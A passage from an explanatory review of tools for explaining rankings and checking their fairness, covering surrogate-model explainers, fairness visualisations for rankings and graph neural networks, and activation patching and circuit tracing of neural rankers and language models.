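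LambdaMART and RankingSVM have high precision but middling NDCG, which suggests that they usually pick suitable universities for the top ten but put them in the wrong order. Their explanations may indicate what separates the leading universities from the rest, but they are weak evidence of why one top-ten university ranks above another. Neither measure covers universities below the model's top ten, where most administrators would look.

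TRIVEA charts how many places each model's prediction was off at every published position. Users can hide items whose error exceeds a limit they choose. In the charts of attribute contributions, items with larger errors appear as smaller dots. Showing error by position is TRIVEA's most useful feature, because a model with a mediocre overall fit may be accurate in the range that matters to the user, and the reverse can also happen.

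#### What a good fit leaves open

TRIVEA explains a surrogate, which can differ from the publisher's formula even if it fits the ranking perfectly. Different formulas can produce the same order, as with the hidden bonuses. The publisher may also use data that it does not release. For example, if a secret reputation survey favours universities with strong research, the surrogate will attribute the survey's effect to research. Yuan and colleagues could test for such errors by applying their method to a ranking with known weights, such as QS, and comparing the attributions with the real formula.

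Their example of American states' finances illustrates the difficulty. An official in New Jersey wants to know why the state fell from 34th place in 2006 to 46th in 2008. Two models, MART and LambdaMART, both fit the 2006 positions closely. They agree on the two most important of 33 attributes, but the third most important attribute in MART is only eighth in LambdaMART. Over all years of this data, LambdaMART had an NDCG of 0.38, the second worst of the six models, compared with 0.63 for MART.

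The official then notices that New Jersey's ratio of tax to income rose while its current assets fell, and concludes that both changes hurt its position. But its pension liabilities rose by half, and other states' finances also changed. A better test would be a what-if edit that restores one 2006 value and reruns the model to see how many places New Jersey recovers. TRIVEA cannot do this on screen because its users import models and explanations computed beforehand.

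TRIVEA also rescales each model's contributions to run from 0 to 1. Yuan and colleagues do this because LIME can give a helpful attribute a negative value when it overlaps with another, which would confuse lay users. But after rescaling, users can't tell whether an attribute near 0 had little effect or a harmful one.

Users can switch from LIME to a second method based on individual conditional expectation lines. The two methods mostly agreed on the university data but agreed less on the states data. In one example, a student using RankingSVM finds that the second method ranks the student–staff ratio as most important, which contradicts LIME. This model follows Podium's design, so it is a weighted sum, and the student could read the ratio's single weight directly. The contradiction reflects how the two methods measure importance.

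Grouping items by rank range can be misleading. Items with similar positions have similar total scores, so an item that scores high on one attribute tends to score low on another. Among the top six university applicants, those with a GPA of 5 rank lower on average than those with a GPA of 4 because their SAT scores are lower. Someone who compared GPA with rank only within this group could wrongly conclude that a higher GPA lowers an applicant's rank.

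Four researchers with doctorates in computing or engineering explored TRIVEA and commented favourably, especially on its display of errors. None was a student or university administrator using it for a real decision, and the study did not measure whether they drew correct conclusions.

### RankViz and RankBooster

*RankViz* (Pereira and Paulovich, 2020) provides linked charts for people who train rankers and need to know what is wrong with their models. The charts show which features matter most to a particular ranking, compare the positions of chosen items, and follow a model through successive rounds of training. Following a model this way is useful when people correct a search engine by marking results as relevant. Pereira notes in *Interactive Learning To Rank And Visual Rank Interpretation* that it is hard to understand how a model changes after each such correction.

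*RankBooster* (Puri, Ku and colleagues, 2020) is a tool for organisations that others rank, in this case universities. The team worked with university ranking experts who already had models for predicting next year's results. A university enters possible values for its attributes, and the models predict its score on each of the ranking publisher's indicators, then its final score and rank. The tool makes 100 predictions for each indicator and shows their range as a measure of uncertainty. It also changes one attribute at a time to estimate the effect on each indicator.

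Another chart gives the probability that the university will beat each rival, although the rivals' results are predictions too.

In the case study, a university preparing its data for QS could choose from a range of values to submit for each attribute, which produced 1,511 scenarios. The university's expert kept the 108 with predicted gains on two variable indicators, then rejected one option because its predictions were skewed towards low scores. The expert was deciding which figures to report, so a better rank would not necessarily have meant a better university. Puri and colleagues do not compare the predictions with the rank the university later received.

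The RankBooster paper acknowledges that the tool treats attributes as independent, although recruiting staff from abroad, for example, raises both a university's total staff and its international staff.

### Which users and questions do the tools cover?

*A Design Space for Explainable Ranking and Ranking Models* (Al Hazwani, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) proposes eight dimensions for comparing such tools. Two are how many items and how many attributes an explanation covers (in each case one, several or all). The others are the type of attribute, the form of display, the level of detail, whether the explanation is local or global, whether it needs access to the model's internals, and whether the model is readable in itself.

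They also distinguish three groups of users. End users want to know why an item is ranked where it is before they make a decision. Data analysts, including journalists looking for bias in public rankings, study many items at once to find general patterns. Model developers need the most detail so that they can find and fix faults. The following comparison applies this scheme to the five tools.

| Tool | Main users | Items covered | Attributes covered |
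|---|---|---|---|
| LineUp | End users and analysts | All | All those in the formula |
| Podium | End users | All, from a few examples | All numeric ones |
| TRIVEA | Ranked organisations and end users | One, a range or all | Eight on screen by default |
| RankViz | Model developers | Several, compared with each other | The most important ones |
| RankBooster | A ranked organisation | One and its rivals | All those it submits |

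Two of these tools serve the organisations being ranked, which do not fit any of the scheme's three groups. For example, a university trying to rise in a ranking is not choosing between items, studying the whole list or repairing the ranker. The scheme also has no dimension for interaction, so it cannot distinguish LineUp's adjustable weights from a printed bar chart. Al Hazwani and colleagues list interaction as future work.

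Al Hazwani and colleagues placed only four existing explainers in their scheme, leaving large parts of it empty. They described three of the four as explaining single results from a model's inputs and outputs. One of those three uses Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients inside a neural network, so it arguably belongs elsewhere in the scheme. The fourth is the additive ranker by Zhuang and colleagues.

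More recent tools have filled some of the gaps and gone beyond the scheme, which covers only numeric and categorical attributes. *ProbeScout* (2026) is for image searches that combine several conditions. It keeps separate evidence for each condition, so an analyst can trace an image's position to the condition it failed, or select a range of positions and look for a common fault. The analyst's judgments then help correct the search. *InfoCIR* (2026) is for searches that combine a picture with a written change to it, and it links changes in the ranking to individual words.

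*CritLens* (2026) uses a language model to find criteria in written reviews, then lets the user weight them explicitly. This suits choices such as hotels, where much of the relevant information is in prose, but a criterion that the language model misreads will distort the ranking however carefully the user weights it. PulseAugur's *New visual analytics tool enhances personalized item ranking creation* reports on Ranking Companion, which is for people who cannot name their criteria. Like Podium, it starts from the items.

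These newer tools serve people who search or choose. TRIVEA and RankBooster remain the closest fit for an organisation that wants to know why others gave it its rank. Both depend on a model that imitates the publisher's ranking.

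## How do visual tools expose unequal treatment in rankings and graph models?

A ranking can have a clear explanation for every item's position and still place most members of one group below most members of another. To detect this, an analyst has to compare the groups, and the result depends on how they are compared. Suppose five applicants from group A and five from group B are ranked in this order.

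| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | A | A | B | A | A | B | A | B | B | B |

Group fairness requires a ranking to treat groups alike. In its most common form, statistical parity, each group's share of the top k places should match its share of all applicants. In an example ranking of ten applicants, groups A and B each hold five places, so a count over the whole list shows no difference. But group A holds 67% of the top three places, 80% of the top five and 71% of the top seven, so the gap varies with k.

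Kuhlman, VanValkenburg and Rundensteiner (2019), in *FARE*, object that checks on the top k ignore the rest of the list, where an institution's rank might decide whether it keeps its funding. Their Rank Parity measure instead counts pairs with one member from each group. The ten applicants form 25 such pairs, and the applicant from group A is ahead in 21 of them, or 84%. Their Rank Equality measure counts only the pairs that the ranking puts in the wrong order. If the order above is correct, the Rank Equality error is zero for both groups, even though group A is ahead in most pairs. This measure requires a correct ranking for comparison, which an auditor often lacks.

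Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar results, whatever their group. If the applicants in fifth and sixth place have almost identical marks but only the top five get an interview, two similar people receive very different results. This can happen even when both belong to the same group.

### How links carry group membership

Withholding people's group from a model does not prevent unequal treatment, because other data can reveal the group. In a graph, the links alone can reveal it. Suppose everyone is linked to all the members of their own group and nobody else, and a GNN averages each person's value with those of their neighbours and gives a positive result if the average is at least 0.5.

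| Group | Own values | Positive results from own values | Average after message passing | Positive results after message passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 2 of 3 | 0.6 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 | 1 of 3 | 0.4 | 0 of 3 |

The groups' values overlap at first, but averaging within each group leaves only the difference between the groups. If all six people were linked to one another, everyone would average 0.5 and get the same result.

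Real graphs are less extreme, but *Fairness in Graph Mining* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes a surplus of links within groups as a common bias that fairness measures designed for independent rows of data cannot capture. According to *MAPPING* (2024), earlier work on the FairVGNN method showed that correlations with a sensitive attribute remain after message passing even when the developer masks the attribute.

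PageRank-style methods use no personal attributes, yet *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) cites evidence that recommendations based on random walks kept women's profiles from becoming the most liked and most commented on. *Promoting fairness in link prediction with graph enhancement* describes a fair PageRank that changes where the algorithm's simulated reader lands after a random jump. An analyst then needs to know what else the correction changed.

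### FairRankVis: comparing a ranking with its corrected version

*FairRankVis* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compares two rankings of the same graph, usually PageRank and a method meant to improve on it. The analyst selects a range of positions, such as the top 50, and one or more attributes. Every combination of attribute values becomes a group with its own colour.

Combining attributes can reveal imbalances in a ranking that do not appear when each attribute is checked separately. In Xie and colleagues' example, 100 nodes of similar rank include 50 men and 50 women, and 50 people from each of two ethnic groups. Yet two of the four combinations of gender and ethnicity have 34 members each, and the other two have only 16 each. The number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added, but FairRankVis has only about ten distinguishable colours for showing them. A difference in a very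 small group may also simply reflect how few such people the data contain.

At group level, linked charts show each group's share of the selected positions in both rankings and its average change in position:

Δ(g) = (1/n) Σ [r′(v) − r(v)]

Here r(v) and r′(v) are node v's positions in the first and second rankings, and the sum covers the n selected members of group g. A negative value means the group moved up. This average can mislead if the analyst selects the top 50 of the second ranking, because it then includes a person who rose from 60th to 45th but excludes one who fell from 45th to 60th.

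At the individual level, FairRankVis marks each node whose rank rose or fell. In a case on the 734-person Facebook network, one user dropped from 11th under PageRank to 21st under AttriRank, which also uses people's attributes. Xie and colleagues treat this as a possible individual bias. But by their own definition, a drop is unfair only if similar people did not also drop, and PageRank's order is not a standard of fairness. The group comparison was more informative. People with one combination of gender and locale held 16 of the top 25 places under AttriRank. The same group was also over-represented under PageRank, which does not use those attributes, so the pattern came mainly from the links.

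FairRankVis also checks for content bias, Xie and colleagues' term for the unequal attention that items with nearly equal scores get when they appear in a numbered list. It clusters nodes whose scores differ by no more than a threshold the analyst sets.

#### The InFoRM case

InFoRM is a method for improving individual fairness. In this case it took PageRank's scores ȳ and looked for new scores y that minimise

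Σ (yᵢ − ȳᵢ)² + α Σ Sᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)²

The first sum keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second penalises differences in score between each pair of similar nodes, where Sᵢⱼ is their similarity and α sets the strength of the penalty. If two nodes with a similarity of 1 have scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and α is 0.5, the new scores are 0.85 and 0.75, which halves the gap but keeps the order.

Xie and colleagues applied InFoRM to 781 users of the Chinese social network Weibo and examined the top 50. Scores moved closer together, as intended. With a threshold of 0.0035, the 50 users fell into six clusters, which contained relatively more people than PageRank's clusters. They conclude that InFoRM reduced the potential for individual bias but increased content bias. The increase in content bias is almost automatic, because a fixed threshold groups more people together when their scores are closer.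 It still shows a weakness of correcting scores and then publishing a numbered list, since readers see the positions but not the narrower gaps.

The group charts showed that women with more than 10 million followers tended to rank above men with as many, but this was already true under PageRank, so InFoRM had not caused it. The charts also showed that men with fewer than 10,000 followers rose by two places on average, which Xie and colleagues read as a possible indirect preference for that group. This is weak evidence because 88% of the top 50 had more than 10,000 followers, so the group had at most six members there.

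Six experts, two of them collaborators on the project, reviewed FairRankVis and gave it an average of 4 out of 5 for user experience. One expert wanted to compare more than two models at once. The review did not test whether the experts judged a ranking's fairness correctly.

### BiaScope: unfairness in embeddings

Developers often compute an embedding once and reuse it for several purposes, such as suggesting friends and targeting advertisements, so a bias in it can spread to all of them. Rissaki, Scarone and colleagues (2022), in *BiaScope*, check the embedding itself. Their individual score adds up the squared distances between a node's embedding and those of its neighbours:

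score(u) = Σ ‖Y[u] − Y[v]‖², summed over the neighbours v of u

The program divides this by the number of neighbours, then by the highest result in the graph, to give a score from 0 to 1. A high score means the embedding places someone far from their friends.

To measure group fairness for a user, BiaScope finds the k people not linked to that user whose embeddings best match the user's, as a friend recommender might. It then subtracts each group's share of these recommendations from an equal share. With two genders, recommending three women and one man gives −0.25 for women and +0.25 for men. BiaScope uses an equal split as the standard even if the network is 70% female.

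The user compares two embeddings side by side, where darker nodes indicate higher unfairness. Selecting a node shows its neighbourhood next to the relevant part of the embedding. On a Facebook network of about 4,000 people, Rissaki and colleagues found that the algorithm Node2Vec was fairer overall than HGCN, whose unfair nodes were concentrated in a few communities.

The overall comparison between embeddings is less reliable than the pattern within each one. If the colours show the normalised scores, each embedding has its own scale. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 10 in one embedding would become 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1, while scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 in another would stay the same. The second embedding would look darker even though its original scores are lower.

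Rissaki and colleagues also examined a user with a high score under Node2Vec. The linked views showed that the user belonged to two groups of friends that the algorithm had placed far apart. With the groups there, no position would have given the user a low score. If one friend is at 0 on a line and another at 4, the best place for the user is 2, which still gives an average squared distance of 4. The chart explains the score well, but the score alone does not establish mistreatment, because almost any embedding that separates two communities will give a high score to a person who connects them.

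Two collaborators and two other researchers from the same institute tried BiaScope and completed its tasks with little or no help. They wanted to load their own embeddings, which the program did not allow.

### GNNFairViz and bias in graph neural networks

*Fairness analysis of graph neural networks for behavioral user modeling* (Purificato, 2024) presents GNNFairViz, a tool with interactive charts for examining a GNN and identifying its biases. The tool accompanies fairness measures that Purificato extended from two groups to several, which matters because merging groups can hide a difference. Suppose a model gives a positive result to 60% of one group, 20% of a second and 40% of a third, all of equal size. If the analyst merges the first two, both resulting groups have a rate of 40% and the model appears fair.

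Purificato could better identify disadvantaged groups by keeping the groups separate and, in some cases, could reassess models that had seemed fair. This finding supports the measures behind the charts but doesn't show that people detect more bias with GNNFairViz than with a table of the same figures.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes two methods for investigating the source of a gap between groups. REFEREE identifies the links that contribute most to bias in a prediction and, separately, those that contribute most to fairness. BIND estimates, without retraining the model, how much the gap would change if the developer deleted a given node from the training data.

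Ordinary explanations are a poor substitute for such methods. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* reports a test of eight explainers on artificial graphs with known degrees of unfairness. When a protected attribute strongly affected the labels, changing that attribute should have changed the explanation. Most explainers returned much the same explanation, so an analyst relying on them could have missed the bias.

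### FairSight: ranking people from a table

Many rankings of people use tables of features, without any links. Ahn and Lin (2019), in *FairSight*, follow such a ranking through three stages: the data, the model and the outcome. To measure individual fairness, they compare how different two people are in the data with how far apart they are in the ranking:

distortion(i, j) = | difference in features − difference in rank |

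Ahn and Lin measure the difference in features with the Gower distance, which puts the difference in each feature on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages the results. The difference in rank must be on the same scale for the two to be comparable. Among ten applicants, for example, a gap of six places is 6/9, or 0.67, of the largest possible gap. If the two applicants differ by 0.10 in their features, the distortion is 0.67 − 0.10 = 0.57.

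FairSight displays this beside measures of group fairness and accuracy. It also checks individual features, including proxies, which correlate with a protected attribute, as a postcode can with ethnicity. The user can remove a suspect feature, choose a model designed for fairness, or reorder the final list. Removing a feature changes the data the model uses for everyone, whereas reordering changes only the outcome, as the hidden bonuses for groups of applicants did.

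Individual fairness depends heavily on which features are used to compare people. If a school mark already reflects unequal teaching, two equally able students look different in the data, and by FairSight's measure a fair ranking should keep them apart. Ahn and Lin report that FairSight did better than the What-If Tool in their user study, but Xie and colleagues note that FairSight handles only one sensitive attribute at a time.

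### Do fairness displays change the rankings people make?

In *Help or Hinder?*, Shrestha, Cachel and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people recruited online to combine three rankings of 30 students into one for awarding scholarships. The combined ranking had to represent all three without favouring or disadvantaging any of five racial groups.

Half of the participants used *FairFuse*, which charts the share of pairs in which each group's member ranks higher. Its summary measure, attribute rank parity (ARP), is the difference between the highest and lowest of these shares, so 0 means parity. The ten applicants from groups A and B would have an ARP of 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. FairFuse also charts how similar the rankings are and has a slider that generates a combined ranking with a chosen level of fairness. The other half used ConsensusFuse, the same program without these additions. All participants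 could drag students up or down.

| Task or result | With fairness features | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Found the advantaged groups in a ranking | 84% | 23% |
| Found the least fair of three rankings | 83% | 40% |
| Found the ranking most favourable to White students | 97% | 81% |
| ARP of the final ranking | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Changes made to reach the final ranking | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The fairer rankings did not clearly reduce agreement with the original rankers. Shrestha and colleagues measured how far the final ranking departed from the three original ones, and found similar disagreement with and without the fairness features. Some people without these features also produced fair rankings, but a few of those rankings were far from what the rankers wanted.

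The difference in ARP is large, and because the program assigned people to conditions at random, it is much better evidence than the expert reviews of the other tools. However, the slider controls ARP, the measure Shrestha and colleagues used to judge the result, so a participant could get a low ARP by moving the slider to the end without understanding the charts. ConsensusFuse had neither the slider nor the charts, so the study can't separate their effects. A third version with the charts but no slider would have separated them. The questions about existing rankings are better evidence for the charts, since the slider didn't help participants answer them.

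Participants' comments suggest that some trusted the slider too much. One moved the threshold to its maximum and wrote, "Then the ranking will be unbiased." Others overlooked the similarity chart, and some compared fairness scores when asked how similar two rankings were. Shrestha and colleagues use "fairness drift" to mean the tendency to move decisions towards whatever the display measures.

### Who chooses the definition of fairness?

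Fairness drift supports a broader objection to these tools, which is that a developer who displays only one fairness measure largely decides what users will try to achieve. Participants in the FairFuse study worked towards statistical parity because the tool's charts and slider used that measure. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this definition, and that a decision that is fair by one definition can be unfair by another.

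Visual tools usually show several fairness measures together so that users can see the conflict and make the choice themselves. Suppose the order of the ten applicants is correct and group A leads in 21 of the 25 mixed pairs. To reach the closest possible split, 13 to 12, an analyst must reverse at least eight correctly ordered pairs in favour of group B. This improves Rank Parity from 84% to 52% but raises group B's Rank Equality error from 0 to 8/25, or 0.32, while group A's can stay at 0. A display with only one of these measures would show either the improvement or the added error, but not both. Different thresholds for two groups of borrowers led to the same kind of conflict.

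Measurements on trained GNNs show that some conflicts between individual and group fairness are avoidable. *GRAPHGINI* (2024) reports that the InFoRM method reduced individual unfairness on a credit dataset from 39.02 to 2.41 but raised disparity between groups from 1.32 to 1.46, where 1 means no disparity. The paper's own method reduced the two figures to 0.22 and 1.00. The original model and the two adjusted versions predicted equally well. An analyst who saw only InFoRM's results might have accepted the higher group disparity as necessary.

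*MMM-fair* (2025) describes a toolkit for comparing models across several protected attributes and fairness definitions at once. It plots the available models on a Pareto front, the set of models for which any alternative that does better on one measure does worse on another, and the user picks a model from this set.

Developers still influence a tool that shows more measures, because they decide which measures and attributes to include. Showing more measures also makes it easier to choose a definition of fairness after seeing which one a favoured model satisfies. Recording the choice and the reasons before looking at the results would make this harder. People must also understand the measures to choose between them, and Shrestha and colleagues cite research in which non-technical users struggled with the charts in many fairness toolkits, including the What-If Tool.

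## Can an analyst intervene inside the model instead of on its input?

An analyst who edits an applicant's marks or deletes a link learns how the output changes, but not which part of the model caused the change. Activation patching tests the model's components individually. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that one component of a neural network computes while processing an input. The analyst runs the network on two inputs, copies one component's activation from the first run into the second, and measures how much the second run's output changes.

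Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind today's language models and many search engines. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and updates a list of numbers for each token layer by layer. In each layer, several attention heads copy information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Each head and block adds its output to the token's list, so an analyst can replace one output without changing earlier ones.

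Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give an example with two unfinished sentences.

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Record how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

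The choice of sentence pair determines which components the test can detect. A component that responds only to whether the text is in English has the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. The analyst would find that component by pairing the Colosseum sentence with its Italian translation.

### Measuring the effect

Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, give the usual formula for a search ranker:

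effect = (patched score − base score) / (source score − base score)

The base score comes from the input that receives the patch, and the source score from the input that supplies it. An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change the score, and 1 means it reproduced the whole difference between the two scores. Suppose a document scores 80, and a copy with one more query word scores 84. The first row below shows a patch that reproduces three-quarters of the difference.

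| Base score | Source score | Patched score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 84 | 83 | 0.75 |
| 80 | 84 | 86 | 1.5 |
| 80 | 78 | 79 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 80.1 | 80.3 | 3 |

In the third row, the extra word and the patch both lowered the score, yet the effect is positive. An analyst who averages effects over many documents would count this as evidence that the component raises scores. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) avoids a similar problem in a language model by using the absolute value of the denominator, which would give −0.5 here. Taking the absolute value doesn't help with the last row, where the two inputs score almost the same and a trivial change produces an enormous effect.

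The results also depend on which output is measured. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a ratio for the importance of the last token of a sentence's subject. The ratio was 4.33 when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer, but 1.22 when they measured the gap between the raw scores of two answers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) favors measuring the change in this gap over counting how often the answer flips. The patching studies of rankers also measure scores, so a component can have a large measured effect without changing any document's position.

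### Sufficient and necessary components

An activation, like a link in a graph neural network, can be enough to produce an output without being necessary for it. An analyst can test whether it is enough by copying it from a run that produces the output into a run that doesn't. Replacing the activation in the first run with its value from the second tests whether the output depends on it.

Suppose component C responds only when A and B are both active. Restoring A alone doesn't activate C because B is still missing, but disrupting either one stops C. If C needs only one of them, restoring either activates C, but disrupting just one doesn't stop it. An analyst who only restores components, or only disrupts them, could therefore miss both A and B.

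Some networks also have backup heads, which become active when another head stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the disabled head appeared to contribute only about 30% of what it normally does.

### Counting query words in a search ranker

Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) applied activation patching to search in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*. They studied TAS-B, a ranker with six layers of 12 attention heads each. It converts the query and the document into separate lists of numbers and uses their dot product as the score.

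They tested TFC1, a rule from search research that, of two documents of equal length, the one containing the query word more often should score higher. For the query "average snowfall nyc", they made two copies of a document and added "snowfall" to the end of one and the filler word "a" to the other. They did this for the top 100 documents for each of about 6,800 queries, then kept the 100 queries whose scores changed most.

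Four of the 72 heads stood out: 0.9 (layer 0, head 9), 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8. Patching them in recovered more than the full increase in score, and disabling them significantly lowered performance. In the earliest heads, the added word attended mainly to other occurrences of itself, as expected of a mechanism that counts repetitions. By the last two layers, the information had moved to a special token at the start of the text, from which TAS-B computes the score.

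The heads had a strong effect on the top 10% of documents for each query and almost none on the bottom 10%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the heads amplify existing signs of relevance. The results cover only the roughly 1.5% of queries that responded most strongly to an extra word, so they show where the counting happens when it matters a lot, but not how often it matters that much.

### What held up in the reproductions

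Savolainen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original team's dataset and found the same four heads. Van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, found that the original code had put the filler word in the wrong place. After correcting this, they found only three of the four heads (0.9, 1.6 and 2.3).

The result also depends on where the extra word goes. When van Marken and Petcu put it at the start of the document, patching the same three heads lowered the score. A head that only counted occurrences would raise the score in both places, so "counting head" is too simple a description.

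Chen and colleagues also tried replacing a query word throughout each document and found no important heads. Van Marken and Petcu dropped this test as unreliable because only 1,029 documents, about 10%, contained the chosen word. In the other pairs, the two documents were identical, so the denominator was zero. The failure to find important heads is therefore weak evidence for the amplification theory.

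Savolainen and colleagues extended the work to Spanish and Chinese. The information again moved from the query words to the special token, but no individual heads stood out, possibly because TAS-B was trained mainly on English. No individual heads stood out in a test of document length either.

Van Marken and Petcu's extension tested TFC2, the rule that each further repetition of a word should add less to the score. They compared documents with K added copies of a word to documents with K + 1, for K from 1 to 10. The extra copy lowered the score, contrary to TFC1, in about 8% of pairs at K = 1 and in 39% at K = 10. They excluded these pairs, so the patching results apply only where the ranker satisfies TFC1.

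In the remaining pairs, heads 1.0 and 1.9 had a strong negative effect, while 0.9 and 1.6 had a mostly positive one. The size of the effects grew logarithmically with K up to K = 5, which van Marken and Petcu read as agreement with TFC2. The formula may explain part of this growth, because the gap between the two documents' scores shrinks as K grows, so a head whose contribution stayed constant would still show a growing effect. If the logarithms are natural, the published curve for heads 1.0 and 1.9 reaches about 11 at K = 5. If this is on the formula's scale, patching one head moved the score about 11 times as far as the extra word did, which suggests that the formula's denominator was close to zero.

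### Three rankers that read the query and document together

A cross-encoder reads the query and document as one text, so its attention heads can compare their words directly. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) studied MiniLM, a small cross-encoder, using path patching, which lets a patch affect only one chosen later component. They traced 13 heads that match query words to identical or similar words in the document. Four heads in a late layer then collect the results, attending differently to common and rare words.

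Lu and colleagues concluded that MiniLM computes something like the word-count formula BM25, with similar words counting as partial matches. When they edited the value that seemed to store a word's rarity, the scores of documents repeating that word mostly moved in the expected direction. They also fitted a weighted sum of the matching and rarity signals to MiniLM's scores. Across 12 datasets, the sum's median correlation with those scores was 0.84, compared with 0.46 for BM25.

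The edit is better evidence of how MiniLM works than the fitted sum, because a sum can approximate a model without combining the signals in the same way. The sum also ranked worse, with a mean NDCG of 0.45, against 0.51 for MiniLM and 0.53 for BM25. MiniLM evidently uses something that the sum leaves out. It may be in the feed-forward blocks, which Lu and colleagues did not analyse.

Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, checked how far such findings generalise. They compared MiniLM, which has 33 million parameters, with two versions of MonoBERT, the larger of which has 340 million. They used four collections of the kind the models had trained on and six from other domains. They judged activation patching too expensive at this scale and used three other methods:

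- gradients, to estimate each component's importance
- learned masks that block as much attention as possible while preserving the ranking
- ablation, which switches off the flow of information between parts of the input

All three models go through similar stages. Query and document words first exchange information. Heads for exact matches are mostly in earlier layers, and heads for similar meanings are in later ones. The results then gather in the query words and finally reach the special token that determines the score. For MiniLM, eight of the ten most important heads were among the 13 matching heads that Lu and colleagues found with a different method, which supports the finding.

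MonoBERT-large refines the evidence after it reaches the special token, whereas MiniLM refines it beforehand, in the query and document words. MiniLM also seems to detect signs that a document is *irrelevant*, as some of its heads attend more strongly between query and document when the two don't match. When Vast and colleagues let the special token attend only to itself and raised the weight of this attention, MiniLM's predicted relevance rose, with a correlation of 0.92. But that experiment used a single query and an unrelated document, so the behaviour of the heads across datasets is stronger evidence.

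Their ablations also showed that deleting attention weights can leave some of the text's information behind. MiniLM kept about 80% of its performance when the special token could receive information only from itself, which should have left the model with nothing to rank by. This happened because a token's attention weights add up to 1 before the ablation. If the special token's weight is 0.3 on itself and 0.7 on the rest of the text, deleting the 0.7 leaves a weight of 0.3 that still depends on that text.

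### How to build an attribution graph

Patching attention heads one by one reveals little about a language model's feed-forward blocks, where a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that replaces these units with more interpretable ones. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from the words of one prompt to the model's next token.

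1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward blocks. Its units, or features, have activations a = JumpReLU(Wx), where x is the input at that layer, W is a table of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the error of the imitation plus a penalty for activity, so only a few features are active at once.
2. Substitute the transcoder for the feed-forward blocks. This gives the replacement model.
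3. For the prompt under study, add back the transcoder's errors and fix the attention weights at their original values. The output now matches the original model's exactly.
4. Draw an edge from each active feature s to each later feature t that it affects. The edge has the value aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.
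6. Label the remaining features and group those with similar roles.

If two features with activations of 2 and 3 connect to a third with strengths of 0.5 and −0.2, the edges have values of 1.0 and −0.6. The third feature receives their sum, 0.4, as input and activates if this exceeds its threshold.

Adding back the errors guarantees the exact match in step 3, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder is good. The replacement model without this correction is a better guide. In an 18-layer test model, the uncorrected version with the largest transcoder reproduced the original's most likely next token on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues made this test harder by excluding prompts on which the original was more than 80% confident, though they also excluded those it got wrong. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%. The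 pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### Testing a graph on 36 + 59

One of their graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, completes "calc: 36+59=". One path estimates the sum at around 92. Another computes the last digit, 5, from one number ending in 6 and the other ending in 9, and together the two paths produce 95.

The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and an intervention tests it. The analyst multiplies a feature's activation by a factor, such as 2 to amplify it or −1 to suppress it, and feeds the result into the original model. The analyst then checks whether later features and the output change as the edges predict. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the path for the last digit collapsed, the rough estimate changed little, and the model output 98. When they suppressed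 "ends in 9", it output 91.

Both answers kept the 9 in the tens place, as the two-path hypothesis predicts. The wrong last digits are harder to explain. An 8 would make sense if the model had added 9 to itself, but by the same reasoning the second answer should have been 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these digits.

### Using the method in a browser

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library for making these graphs, with an interactive version on the website Neuronpedia. Users can click on a feature to see the texts that activate it and the features connected to it, and can combine nodes into labelled groups. Lin (2025) reports in *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* that Neuronpedia later added interventions, so users can test a graph without writing code. In the Learning Interpretability Tool, by comparison, users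 usually edit the input sentence.

The library's page, *circuit-tracer*, says that users can set features to any value and watch the output change, provided the model already has a trained transcoder. Outsiders therefore cannot use the tool on a commercial model whose weights are secret, and someone has to pay to train a transcoder for each new open model. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

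### Objections and replies

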